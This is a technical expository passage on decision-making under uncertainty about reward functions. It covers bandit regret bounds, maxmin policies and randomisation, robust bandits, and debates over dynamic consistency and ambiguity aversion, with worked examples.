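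A player that sees only the reward of its chosen action needs more randomness. The algorithm Exp3 spreads a small share of its choices evenly over all the actions, so it never stops trying any of them. It also divides each observed reward by the probability it gave to the chosen action. An action that had a 10 per cent chance and earned 1 gets credit for 10, which makes up on average for the rounds when the player did not choose it. Auer and colleagues prove a regret bound proportional to T^(2/3) over T rounds, which is about 1,230 for two actions and 10,000 rounds. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than a multiple of √(KT) with K actions, a rate that later algorithms achieve.

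Low regret doesn't guarantee a high reward. If nature alternates between r1 and r2, the best single action earns only T/2, so an agent that earns T/2 has no regret. A timetable that switches actions whenever nature switches rewards would earn T. Auer and colleagues therefore extend their method to compare the player with the best of a list of strategies, which could include timetables. The list can be long because the regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies.

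Their results also connect regret with maxmin. If a player uses Exp3 in a repeated game without knowing the payoffs, its average payoff per round approaches the maxmin value of the game, even if the opponent knows the payoffs and the algorithm. The player doesn't need to be able to calculate the maxmin strategy. However, getting the maxmin value doesn't guarantee low regret, since an agent that flips a fair coin forever gets its maxmin value but can have a regret of T/2.

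This connection weakens in tasks with states. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the agent repeatedly goes left or right from a central state. The reward arrives one step after the choice, so the opponent can see which way the agent went and then put the reward in the other place. The agent therefore earns nothing under any policy, even a randomised one. Always going left or always going right would have collected many of the rewards the opponent placed, so the agent's average regret never falls to zero.

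The comparison with hindsight is also odd in such a case, because the opponent would have set different rewards if the agent had followed a different policy. Yu and colleagues therefore assume that the reward functions do not respond to the agent. They defend this assumption for cases where the agent is one of many and its choices barely affect the outcome, such as a single driver in heavy traffic.

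Under this assumption, their algorithm brings the average regret to zero in tasks where every stationary policy settles into a single long-run pattern. It works in phases that slowly get longer. At the start of each phase, it computes the best policy for the average of all past reward functions, and throughout the phase it adds a little random noise when it compares actions. The noise stops the policy from changing abruptly from one phase to the next. Yu and colleagues say the maxmin solution may be "too conservative" when the opponent is not an adversary, because it doesn't exploit any regularity in the rewards.

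### When the goal does not change

The case for randomising afresh against a nature that changes the reward is of little relevance to an agent whose designers have one goal that it does not know. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) list several reasons why a reward function may vary, including that the designer is uncertain about the right reward and that users may want different things in each interaction. Both can motivate a randomised policy, but in the first case the same unknown reward function may apply throughout.

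Treating a fixed goal as if it changed has two drawbacks. The first affects an agent that cannot randomise. Suppose it also has a compromise action that earns 0.4 under both r1 and r2. If the agent assumes the reward function can change, it chooses the compromise, which guarantees 0.4T, over alternation, which guarantees 0. But if the reward function is fixed, alternation would have earned 0.5T for certain (for even T).

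The second drawback is that the agent ignores evidence. If it believes that the reward function in the next episode is unrelated to the last one, its worst-case calculation gives it no reason to stop flipping coins. It earns about 50 over 100 episodes, although after observing one reward it could have earned 1 in every later episode.

The opposite mistake can be worse. An agent that bases all its later choices on its first reward earns nothing after the first episode if an adversary then switches permanently to the other reward function. The choice of model should therefore depend on what could make the reward function change, and on whether that cause could depend on the agent's behaviour. If each episode has a new user, the model should allow for change, but usually not for change that responds to the agent's past actions. In that case, a single coin flip at the start gives the same expected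 total reward as a flip in every episode, but the luck of the single flip does not average out if most users happen to want the same thing.

### Observing a fixed reward function

Suppose now that one reward hypothesis applies to the whole series and the agent sees its reward after each episode. In the two-action example, the agent can identify the right hypothesis from one reward. If it plays a1 and earns 1, r1 is right, and if it earns 0, r2 is right.

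An agent that starts with a1 and then chooses whichever action the first reward shows to be better earns T under r1 and T − 1 under r2, so it guarantees T − 1. If it instead flips a fair coin to choose its first action, its expected reward is 1/2 in the first episode and 1 in each later one, for an expected total of T − 1/2 under either reward function. No policy can guarantee a higher expected total, because the expected first rewards under r1 and r2 add up to 1 and no later reward can exceed 1.

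The coin therefore raises the guarantee by half a unit, however long the series is. The guarantee rises from 0 to 1/2 in a single episode and from 99 to 99.5 over 100 episodes, an improvement of about half a per cent. The agent has no reason to flip again after the first episode.

Grand-Clément gives the discounted version. With discount factor γ, the episodes after the first have total weight γ/(1 − γ), so the observing agent can guarantee 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ).

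| γ | Rewards unseen, fair coin | Rewards seen, no coin | Rewards seen, coin in first episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 1.167 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99 | 99.5 |

Grand-Clément uses this to explain why, in the unobserved problem, a policy that depends on the past can never have a better worst case than the best stationary one, although it seems obvious that the agent could learn. The usual definition of a history includes states and actions but not rewards. An agent whose history includes its rewards has more policies to choose from, and some of them have a better worst case.

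Feedback that arrives late makes the coin less important. If the agent sees nothing until it has completed d episodes, it can guarantee d/2 for those episodes by flipping a coin, and then T − d for the rest. Alternation guarantees the same total when d is even, and the coin adds half a unit only when d is odd. For example, if reports come after every ten episodes, an agent that alternates in the first ten and then follows the evidence earns exactly 95 in 100 episodes.

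Noisy rewards slow the agent down more. If the better action gives a reward of 1 only slightly more often than the other, the agent needs many episodes to tell them apart. Auer and colleagues base their lower bound on such a case, where the difference between the actions is roughly √(K/T), too small for the agent to detect reliably within T rounds. The agent's loss then grows with √T instead of staying at half a unit.

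Even so, the agent doesn't need to randomise to achieve low regret when the reward distributions are fixed. A standard algorithm called UCB ("upper confidence bound") optimistically estimates each action's reward as its average so far plus an allowance for uncertainty, then plays the action with the highest estimate. If the estimate was too optimistic, the agent learns from the result and the allowance shrinks. Kosoy (2024) observes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that randomising does not improve on the best possible regret in this setting. This is true of how fast regret grows, although in the two-action example the coin still reduces regret by half a unit.

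But an agent that cannot remember what it has tried may do better by randomising. Eysenbach and Levine describe a cookie hidden in one of two jars, where an agent that always looks in the same jar may never find it. They consider policies that stay the same between attempts, and count the attempts until the agent succeeds. If the policy looks in the right jar with probability π, it needs 1/π attempts on average. If p is the prior probability that the cookie is in a given jar, the policy that needs the fewest attempts on average chooses that jar with probability proportional to √p.

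Suppose the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8. An agent without memory does best by looking there two-thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 attempts on average, compared with 2 if it flips a fair coin. An agent that remembers its first attempt can try the left jar and then the right one, which takes 1.2 attempts on average and never more than 2. Repeated randomisation makes up for the lack of memory, much as it does for an agent that cannot alternate because it does not know the episode number.

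### When observation cannot raise the worst case

The gain from observing rewards depends on which reward functions are possible. Suppose the agent also considers every weighted average of r1 and r2. Then for each q between 0 and 1, there is a reward function that gives q for a1 and 1 − q for a2. A set that contains every weighted average of its members is convex.

At q = 1/2, both actions earn 1/2 in every episode, so every policy earns T/2, even one that sees all its rewards or knew the reward function from the start. No policy can therefore guarantee more than T/2, and a policy that chooses by fair coin guarantees that much without observing any rewards.

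Grand-Clément proves the general result for any convex and compact set of reward functions. Let v be the best guarantee that the agent can achieve without seeing rewards. The expected return is linear in the reward function and in the state-action frequencies, so the minimax theorem applies, and the order of the maximum and the minimum does not matter:

max over π of min over r of R(π, r) = min over r of max over π of R(π, r) = v

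The set therefore contains a reward function r* under which the best policy earns only v. An agent that observes its rewards can't do better under r* than one that knew r* from the start, so its worst case is at most v. Some stationary policy already guarantees v without observing the rewards.

This argument fails when the set contains only r1 and r2. An agent that knows which one is right earns T in either case, twice the T/2 it can guarantee without observing the reward.

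Being uncertain between r1 and r2 is different from knowing that the reward function is an average of them. An agent that gives r1 and r2 even odds expects 1/2 from either action in the first episode, as does an agent that knows the reward function is their average, with q = 1/2. But the first agent learns which hypothesis is right after observing one reward, while the second has nothing to learn. Adding priors over r1 and r2 to the agent's set therefore leaves the value of observation unchanged, but if averaged reward functions are added, observation has no value in the worst case.

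Observation can still help in practice, despite convexity. Suppose rewards are noise-free. The agent flips a coin in the first episode, works out q from its reward and plays the better action from then on. Its expected total is 1/2 + (T − 1) × max{q, 1 − q}, which is never below T/2. If q is 0.9 and T is 100, it earns 89.6 on average, while an agent that keeps flipping earns 50. Both have the same worst-case total, T/2 at q = 1/2, so they tie under maxmin. An agent that uses maxmin should therefore break such ties in favour of the policy that learns.

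In other cases, a maxmin agent chooses not to learn the reward function. Suppose that a1 earns 1 under r1 and 0 under r2, while a2 earns 1/2 under both. Always playing a2 guarantees T/2. Trying a1 once would reveal the reward function but reduce the total under r2 to (T − 1)/2, so a maxmin agent never tries it. Over 100 episodes, it gives up a possible gain of 50 to avoid a possible loss of 1/2. The set {r1, r2} is not convex, but even an agent that knew the reward function would earn only T/2 under r2, which has the same effect as convexity. An agent that minimised its largest regret would not play a2 throughout.

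### Learning how far nature can go

An agent may not know whether its reward function is fixed. Kosoy has a framework for such cases, originally called imprecise bandits. Each hypothesis assigns each action, or arm, a set of probability distributions over outcomes, called a credal set. The true hypothesis stays the same, but in each round nature may pick any distribution from the arm's set, and its choice may depend on earlier rounds. The agent tries to learn which sets nature picks from and doesn't have to predict the picks themselves.

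In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent sets the timing of a city's traffic lights each day. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema varies unpredictably and may depend on the lights. The agent can learn the expected total number of trips, but it plans for the worst split instead of trying to learn the actual one.

Kosoy measures regret against the maxmin value of the true hypothesis:

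regret = T × max over arms x of min over P in h*(x) of E_P[r] − the agent's expected total

where h* is the true hypothesis and h*(x) is its credal set for arm x. This is a weaker standard than the best action in hindsight, because an agent meets it by doing as well as it could if it knew nature's limits and nature then did its worst.

Nature sees the arm before it picks a distribution. If the arms were a1 and a2, randomising between them would achieve nothing. Kosoy points out that a randomised decision can count as an arm. In the two-action example, the arm is the probability x of playing a1. Nature sees x but not how the coin lands, so the fair coin keeps its value.

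Three hypotheses cover the cases discussed so far: that r1 always applies, that r2 always applies, and that either may apply in any episode. If the agent knew which hypothesis was true, it could guarantee 1 per episode under the first two and 1/2 under the third. A simple policy does almost as well without knowing:

- Flip a fair coin in the first episode.
- Play the action that suits the observed reward function for as long as the evidence supports it.
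- After the first reward that contradicts it, flip a fair coin in every episode.

If the reward function never changes, the agent's expected total is T − 1/2. If it does change, the worst case is a change in the second episode. The agent then expects 1/2 from the first episode, 0 from the second and (T − 2)/2 from the rest, or (T − 1)/2 in all. Its regret is at most half a unit under each hypothesis, so allowing for change loses very little reward here. Over 100 episodes, the agent expects 99.5 if the reward function is fixed and at least 49.5 if it is not.

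*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) shows that this is a general property. If an agent has low regret under every hypothesis in its class, its average reward is close to or above the highest maxmin value among the hypotheses that are true of its environment. For example, when r1 always applies, the hypothesis "either may apply" is also true, but the agent's average reward approaches 1, the higher of the two maxmin values.

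Their framework also covers tasks with states that restart after each episode, if the policy for a whole episode is treated as a single action. For these tasks, they prove a regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, whereas the bound in earlier work grew with the 2/3 power. They don't measure regret against the best action in hindsight, because that regret can grow exponentially with episode length. However, their algorithm may take too long to run.

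*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for a special case in which the reward is linear and unknown linear equations constrain the average outcome. Its regret grows roughly with √T, which is the best possible rate. In a simpler version, the agent plays the same arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. It widens the range of averages it considers possible only if this average lies outside that range. For the next block, it chooses the arm with the best worst case within the current range. The agent never has to learn about things that nature could do but never does.

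Kosoy and Pathak are interested in this problem because of AI alignment. An AI system's environment includes people and other AI systems, so the system is unlikely to have an exact model of it. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of their special case are NP-hard, so no fast algorithm for them exists unless P = NP.

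## Whether a maxmin agent keeps to its plan

The guarantees calculated so far hold only if the agent carries out the policy it chose at the start. An agent that can reconsider partway through a series of episodes may abandon that policy, because the maxmin rule can favour a different plan when it is applied again to the choices that remain.

### Dynamic consistency and consequentialism

An agent is dynamically consistent if it still prefers the plan it chose in advance when the time comes to carry it out. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* defines consequentialism for decision trees as the principle that preferences at a decision point depend only on the remaining uncertainty and on the payoffs the agent can still reach from there. Forgone payoffs, events that did not occur and past actions do not affect these preferences. This principle is unrelated to the moral theory of the same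 name.

*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) gives formal versions. Let E be something the agent may learn, let f and g be plans, and write fEg for the plan that follows f if E is true and g otherwise.

- Dynamic consistency: after learning E, the agent ranks f above g exactly when it ranks fEg above g in advance.
- Consequentialism: if f and g have the same results whenever E is true, the agent is indifferent between them after learning E.

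Dynamic consistency in this strict form implies consequentialism. If f and g have the same results whenever E is true, then fEg is the same as g, so the agent is indifferent between fEg and g. A weaker form requires only that the agent carry out the plan it chose at the start. An agent can meet this requirement without being a consequentialist, by letting the past influence its choices.

A Bayesian agent satisfies both conditions. It values a plan at a weighted average of the plan's values after each thing the agent might learn, so the best plan consists of the best choice in each case. This can fail under the maxmin rule, because the prior that is worst for a whole plan need not be worst for the part that remains.

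### After the coin has landed

Once a fair coin has selected a1 in a single episode, taking a1 has a worst case of 0, while flipping again would still be worth 1/2. The maxmin rule therefore favours another flip after every flip, so an agent that can flip as often as it likes never acts.

Limiting the number of flips does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent can flip up to ten times, and each flip lowers its payoff by 0.01. After each of the first nine flips, obeying is worth 0 and the remaining flips would lower its payoff by at most 0.09, so it flips again. It has to obey the tenth, which leaves it with a guarantee of 0.4, compared with 0.49 if it had obeyed the first.

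Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replies that the flip already made still counts. His example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son points out that she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks for another toss. She refuses, because he has had his chance. On Machina's view, a risk that someone has already borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it is still relevant.

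In the two-action example, an agent that reasons like the mother still counts the 1/2 chance of a2 that it had before the flip. It values obeying at ½V(a1, r) + ½V(a2, r), which is 1/2 under both hypotheses. If it flipped again only after a1, its overall probability of playing a1 would be 1/4, so its guarantee would fall to 1/4. If it flipped again after either result, the overall odds would stay even and it would gain nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to flip again, but it is no longer a consequentialist, because it counts an action it can no longer take if it obeys.

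Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend this reasoning for coin tosses that decide who gets a good. If one person would get a second toss after losing the first, that person's overall chance is three-quarters and the other's is one-quarter, which is no longer fair. They also argue that a person benefits from having a chance at the good even if they lose the toss, and that disobeying the coin destroys this benefit.

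Their defence also applies when the reward hypotheses represent the interests of different people. It fits less well when r1 and r2 are two guesses about what one person wants, because that person gains little from the agent having had an even chance of guessing right. The agent then has a more modest reason to obey the coin, which is that the guarantee of 1/2 applies to the policy of flipping and obeying, and an agent that disobeys is following a different policy.

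A single initial flip is the plan most exposed to this problem. Once the coin has selected a1 for a series of T episodes, continuing has a worst case of 0, while flipping again guarantees T/2. The agent has the same reason to restart before every later episode, since with n episodes left, continuing has a worst case of 0 and flipping again guarantees n/2.

An agent has much less reason to abandon a plan that flips a coin in each episode. Between episodes, if it considers only the n episodes still to come, flipping in each one guarantees n/2, and no other plan guarantees more. It can be tempted to deviate only between a flip and the action that follows, when half a unit is at stake. A policy that draws an action and takes it in a single step removes that opportunity.

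### After some episodes have passed

An agent may abandon a timetable even though the timetable involves no coin flip whose result the agent could disobey. Suppose there are two episodes and the agent plans to play a1 and then a2, which guarantees a total of 1. After playing a1, it reconsiders and looks only at the remaining episode. Playing a2 there has a worst case of 0, while flipping a fair coin between a1 and a2 guarantees an expected reward of 1/2, so the agent flips. Its expected total is now 1 + 1/2 under r1 and 0 + 1/2 under r2, so the guarantee for the whole series has fallen from 1 to 1/2.

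Over a longer series, the agent can lose almost all of its guaranteed reward by putting off a2. With two or more episodes left, there is always an optimal plan that starts with a1 and compensates by playing a2 later. If the agent repeatedly adopts such a plan, plays a1, and then plans afresh for the remaining episodes, it plays a1 in every episode except the last, where only the fair coin is optimal. Over 100 episodes, it expects 99.5 under r1 and 0.5 under r2, so its guarantee is 1/2 instead of 50. Yet each plan was optimal for the episodes that remained when the agent adopted it.

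An agent that foresees its own behaviour can limit the damage. In the series of two episodes, it knows that it will flip a coin in the second. If it plays a1 with probability x in the first, its expected totals are x + 1/2 under r1 and (1 − x) + 1/2 under r2, so x = 1/2 guarantees an expected total of 1. The agent therefore flips a coin in each episode, which gives the same guarantee as the timetable but makes the actual total less predictable.

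The simpler remedy is for the agent to keep a running total of its reward under each function. After playing a1, it has earned 1 under r1 and 0 under r2. Playing a2 brings the totals to 1 and 1, while flipping a coin brings the expected totals to 1.5 and 0.5. An agent that applies the maxmin rule to the totals for the whole series therefore plays a2, as planned.

Counting running totals need not violate consequentialism, though it may appear to. The agent has not seen its rewards, so it does not know whether it has already earned 1 or 0, and the answer depends on the same unknown fact as the next reward. If the agent cares about its final total, the reward from past episodes is part of an outcome the agent is still uncertain about.

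*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) shows when an agent can safely ignore the past. In its model, a person's utility at each date leaves out earlier consumption. This cannot change how the remaining plans rank, because people in the model always know what they have consumed, so past consumption adds the same amount to every plan under every prior. An unseen past reward adds different amounts under different hypotheses, so leaving it out can change the ranking.

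An agent that keeps a running total will still abandon some plans. Suppose the agent has played a1 in the first of 100 episodes and compares the worst cases of its possible plans. The table shows the result for three ways of counting. The last column adds what the agent would have earned if its past flips had landed the other way, as Machina's reply requires.

| Plan | Remaining episodes only | With running totals | With running totals and past flips |
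|---|---|---|---|
| Continue after a single initial flip | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Continue per-episode flips | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50 |
| Continue strict alternation | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Best available plan | 49.5 | 50 | 50 |

An agent that looks only ahead keeps to per-episode flips and abandons alternation. An agent with running totals does the reverse, because after a1 it would rather play a2 and even up the totals than flip again. This change of plan is harmless, since flipping in the first episode and then playing whichever action is behind gives the same expected total as per-episode flips and a steadier result. It still violates dynamic consistency in the strict sense, because after the first flip the agent strictly prefers a plan that it ranked as equally good beforehand.

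The agent keeps to the single initial flip only in the last column. Once the coin has landed on a1, following the plan will bring its totals to 100 under r1 and 0 under r2, and only the series of a2 that would have followed the other result balances them. To keep to the plan, the agent has to give weight to rewards that it never earned and can no longer earn by following it.

### When information arrives

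An agent can also abandon its plan after learning something, even if what it learns doesn't help it tell which reward function is right. This happens in Grand-Clément's example with an unknown number u between 0 and 1, where the agent acts once and is equally likely to start in s0 or s1. The best plan is to play a1 in s0, which earns 1 − u, and to flip a fair coin in s1 between a1, which earns 0, and a2, which earns 2u − 1.

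If the agent plays a1 with probability y in s1, its expected reward is

½(1 − u) + ½(1 − y)(2u − 1)

The expected reward is linear in u, so it is lowest at u = 0 or u = 1. It is y/2 when u = 0 and (1 − y)/2 when u = 1. The smaller of the two is largest at y = 1/2, where the expected reward is 1/4 for every value of u.

Suppose the agent is in s1. Playing a1 earns 0 for certain, while flipping the coin earns u − 1/2 on average, which is −1/2 in the worst case, so the agent plays a1. In s0, it also plays a1, whose worst case is 0, against −1 for a2. The agent therefore plays a1 in both states. Its expected reward in advance is ½(1 − u), and its guarantee falls from 1/4 to 0.

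The agent learns nothing about its reward function u from the starting state. But once it knows that it is in s1, it no longer counts the reward it might have earned in s0. Before it knew its starting state, that reward offset the possible losses from the coin.

Over a series of episodes, an agent that counts the reward it has already earned can have a reason to randomise again. Suppose there are two episodes, and the agent earned 1 − u in the first by starting in s0 and playing a1. If the second episode starts in s1, its expected total is (1 − u) + (1 − y)(2u − 1), which is y when u = 0 and 1 − y when u = 1. A fair coin guarantees an expected total of 1/2, while either action alone guarantees 0. The agent therefore prefers to flip the coin, because the reward it actually earned from s0 offsets the risk in s1.

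Information that does bear on the reward function causes a similar problem. Epstein and Schneider show this with another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. In the equivalent reward problem, exactly one of three hypotheses, R, B and G, is right. R has probability 1/3, B has probability b, which is between 1/6 and 1/2, and G has probability 2/3 − b. The agent acts once, betting on either R or B. Either bet earns 1 if the hypothesis it backs is right or if G is right.

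In advance, the bet on B succeeds under B or G, which together have probability b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 whatever b is. The bet on R succeeds with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which falls to 1/2 when b = 1/2. The agent therefore plans to bet on B.

The agent learns whether G is right before it acts. If G is right, both bets earn 1, so the agent can choose either. If G is wrong, the agent updates prior by prior, applying Bayes' rule separately for each value of b. The prior probability of "not G" is 1/3 + b, so the probability of R becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b) and that of B becomes b/(1/3 + b). These are 2/3 and 1/3 when b = 1/6, and 2/5 and 3/5 when b = 1/2.

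| Choice | Expected reward in advance | Worst case in advance | Expected reward after "not G" | Worst case after "not G" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on R | 1 − b | 1/2 | (1/3)/(1/3 + b) | 0.4 |
| Bet on B | 2/3 | 2/3 | b/(1/3 + b) | 1/3 |
| Fair coin between the bets | 5/6 − b/2 | 7/12 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

After learning "not G", the agent prefers the bet on R to the bet on B, and it prefers the fair coin to both bets and to every other mixture of them. At b = 1/3, R and B are equally likely, so every mixture earns 1/2, but any uneven mixture earns less than 1/2 for some other b.

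An agent that abandons its plan and switches to the coin earns 1 if G is right and 1/2 on average otherwise. This lowers its guarantee, calculated in advance, from 2/3 to 7/12. If it has no coin, it switches to R and the guarantee falls to 1/2. As in the example with two starting states, the plan relied on an offset. If B is less probable, G is more probable by the same amount, so the bet on B was safe as long as G could still be right.

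Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic for this urn. An agent could restore consistency by enlarging its set of priors to the rectangular hull, but the agent would then prefer the bet on R from the start. They attribute the problem to bets, such as the bet on B, whose payoffs will not be fully settled by the next piece of information. They argue that it does not arise in the typical models of economics and finance.

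### Whether changing the plan is irrational

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, treat such results as a reason to reject ambiguity aversion altogether. They argue that anyone who regards Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding information or being influenced by sunk costs. The dispute turns on four premises that conflict:

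- The agent's preferences in advance are those of the maxmin rule.
- The agent values a plan only by its final payoffs in each case, regardless of when it learns things and makes its choices. Decision theorists call this reduction.
- The agent is a consequentialist.
- The agent carries out the plan that it preferred in advance.

Changing what both bets earn under G from 1 to 0 shows the conflict. In advance, the bet on R now guarantees 1/3 and the bet on B only 1/6, so the agent plans to bet on R, whereas it planned to bet on B when G paid 1. But after the agent learns "not G", the two versions of the problem are identical, because G has been ruled out. A consequentialist must make the same choice in both, so it breaks its plan in at least one. Siniscalchi describes the conflict as a choice of two from three properties: full freedom in one's attitude to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic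 consistency.

Giving up consequentialism lets the agent bet on B in one version and on R in the other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such an agent is influenced by sunk costs. Suppose that both bets earn 0 under G unless the agent first pays a fee of 0.1, which raises the reward under G to 1. Paying and betting on B guarantees 2/3 − 0.1, or about 0.57, while not paying and betting on R guarantees 1/3, so the agent pays. If it then learns "not G", the fee has brought no benefit, but the agent still bets on B because it paid, when it would otherwise have bet on R.

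Siniscalchi answers that this is what giving up consequentialism means, so it is not a contradiction. But he shares some of the unease, because such an agent can receive the same information in two decision trees and perceive a different amount of ambiguity in each.

The case for counting the past is weaker for Ellsberg's urn than for the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson defend obeying a coin toss but do not extend that argument to the urn. The bet on B was attractive because it had a known 2/3 chance of winning before the agent learned anything, but once the agent learns "not G", that chance is unknown. Bradley and Stefánsson see no lasting benefit in keeping to the bet then, and think that doing so would ignore a change in what the agent knows.

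Bradley and Stefánsson reject reduction instead. An agent that will receive information before it chooses is in a different position from one that must choose now, even if the list of final payoffs is the same. It should expect its ambiguity to change and plan accordingly. On this view, 2/3 is the value of betting on B immediately, and it was a mistake to assign the same value to a plan that includes a later choice. This avoids the inconsistency but does not help an agent secure the guarantee of 2/3 if the information arrives anyway.

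The remaining option is to accept that preferences change and ask how a sensible agent would cope. A naive agent follows its current preference at each point without foreseeing that it will change. Siniscalchi agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that this is not rational. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and chooses the best of the plans it will actually follow.

A sophisticated agent may avoid information. Suppose the agent with the urn can choose to learn whether G is right before it bets. It knows that learning "not G" would make it flip a coin, which would reduce its guarantee from 2/3 to 7/12. It would therefore pay up to 1/12 to remain ignorant, or up to 1/6 if it had no coin and would switch to R. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld criticised maxmin for this willingness to pay to avoid free information in *A Contrast between Two Decision Rules for Use with (Convex)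 Sets of Probabilities* (2004). A Bayesian never has a reason to pay for ignorance in a decision of this kind.

Siniscalchi argues that such an agent refuses to learn about G for the sake of commitment, not because it dislikes information. Refusing keeps the agent uninformed, but it also ensures that its later choice will follow its present preferences, and the agent accepts a loss to secure this second effect. If it could commit to a plan, information could never hurt it, because it could commit to ignoring what it learned. The table separates the two effects by comparing guarantees in three examples, assuming that the agent acts on the results of its coin tosses.

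| Example | No information | Information, binding plan | Information, free to change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn with R, B and G | 2/3 | 2/3 | 7/12 |
| Two starting states | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Two episodes of the two-action example, first reward seen | 1 | 3/2 | 3/2 |

In the urn example, the information doesn't help an agent that can commit to a plan, and it harms one that can't. In the example with two starting states, an agent that couldn't tell the states apart would have to use the same odds in both and could guarantee only 0. Knowing the state raises the guarantee to 1/4 if the agent can commit to a plan, but without commitment the guarantee falls back to 0. Siniscalchi constructs a decision tree with the same property. In the last row, the first reward reveals the right hypothesis, so the agent has nothing left to hedge against and keeps to its plan without commitment.

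Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that a wish to bind oneself needs a justification. A smoker who throws away their cigarettes is fighting an urge that reasoning cannot remove. But a set of priors, they argue, is a mental construct, and a person who sees that it leads to plans they will not follow can change it. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should consider only preferences that people keep after thinking about their inconsistency, and that anyone who still criticises those preferences is expressing their own taste for dynamic consistency.

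Siniscalchi's answer convincingly defends a person who already has such preferences. It is less convincing when someone is still deciding which rule an artificial or human decision-maker should follow, because that person has no settled preferences to respect and can count the lost guarantee as a reason against the rule.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, try to show that this loss is general. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to give up, for no gain, something it could have kept for free. Instead of the maxmin rule, they assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that the agent satisfies Learning Elimination, which means that after learning something, it compares options only by what they yield in the cases that are still possible.

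Applied to the two-action example, their argument uses two tickets, one that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and one that pays 1 if r1 is right. A maxmin agent that considers every prior values the heads ticket at 1/2 and the r1 ticket at 0. It then learns only whether the coin matches the correct hypothesis (heads with r1, or tails with r2).

If they match, the two tickets pay in the same cases, so the agent must be indifferent between them. If they don't match, the heads ticket pays exactly when r2 is right. The agent knows no more about r2 than about r1, so it is indifferent again. Whatever it learns, it no longer prefers the heads ticket, which it strictly preferred in advance.

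If r1 has probability q, a match through heads has probability q/2 and a match through tails has probability (1 − q)/2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads given a match is q, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The agent knew that the chance of heads was 1/2, but after learning of the match it is as uncertain about the coin as it is about the hypothesis, an effect statisticians call dilation.

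Elga and Gustafsson prove that every agent that satisfies their assumptions and prefers the less ambiguous bet both for and against a proposition faces a foreseeable reversal of this kind. They then argue that such an agent is vulnerable to a money pump. Seidenfeld's earlier result (1988) required a strong form of backward induction, in which agents expect to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson don't use that assumption, so a defender of ambiguity aversion can't answer them by rejecting it.

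A follower of Machina would reject the premise Learning Elimination, because it rules out giving weight to an outcome that a flip could have had but didn't. The premise allows running totals, since those record rewards under hypotheses that are still possible. An agent can therefore keep to a timetable while accepting everything that Elga and Gustafsson assume, but it can't defend keeping to a single initial flip in the same way. The losses don't depend on someone making clever offers either. The agent that kept putting off a2 for 100 episodes reduced its own guarantee to 1/2.

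Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern explain the inconsistency differently in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2011). They describe the agent as playing against a bookie who picks a probability distribution from the set, either before or after finding out what the agent will learn. Each timing gives a coherent game, and the agent appears inconsistent because it switches from one game to the other. With the urn, the agent plans for a bookie who has to choose b once, then reconsiders as if the bookie could choose b again after "not G".

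If the reward function and the odds are settled before the agent starts, nobody picks a new b when the information arrives, so the game with a single early choice describes the situation better. In that game, always betting on B earns 2/3 on average for every b. Flipping a coin after "not G" earns 5/6 − b/2, which falls from 3/4 at b = 1/6 to 7/12 at b = 1/2. Changing the plan therefore earns more if b is below 1/3 and less if b is above 1/3. An agent that changes its plan may well earn more, but it gives up part of the guarantee it adopted the maxmin rule to get.

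## Recursive evaluation with rectangular sets of priors

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider keep a maxmin agent to its plan by requiring a set of priors they call rectangular. The worst prior for the whole plan then consists of the worst beliefs at each step, so the agent can plan backwards from its last decision and has no reason to change the plan later. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) notes that this approach keeps both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, while other approaches give up one or the other.

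### From an event tree to a rectangular set

Epstein and Schneider start from an event tree. At each date, the tree divides the possible states of the world into events that the agent can tell apart. Each event is a node of the tree and splits into finer events as information arrives. In the urn example, the agent knows nothing about the ball at date 0, learns whether it is green at date 1, and learns its colour at date 2.

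A plan gives a payoff at every node. The payoff may be a lottery with known odds, but it can depend only on what the agent knows at that node.

At each node, the agent has a set of probability distributions over the nodes that can come next. Epstein and Schneider place no restriction on these one-step-ahead sets. The sets can be wide at one node and narrow at another, and they can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the model allows for learning. Choosing one distribution at every node and multiplying the probabilities along each path gives a prior for the whole tree. The rectangular set contains the priors from every possible combination of choices.

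If the agent starts with a set C that lacks this form, it can enlarge C to its rectangular hull. Suppose the agent will learn which of the events E1, …, En is true. Bastianello and colleagues write the members of the hull as

Q = sum over i of P0(Ei) × Pi(· | Ei), with P0, P1, …, Pn all taken from C

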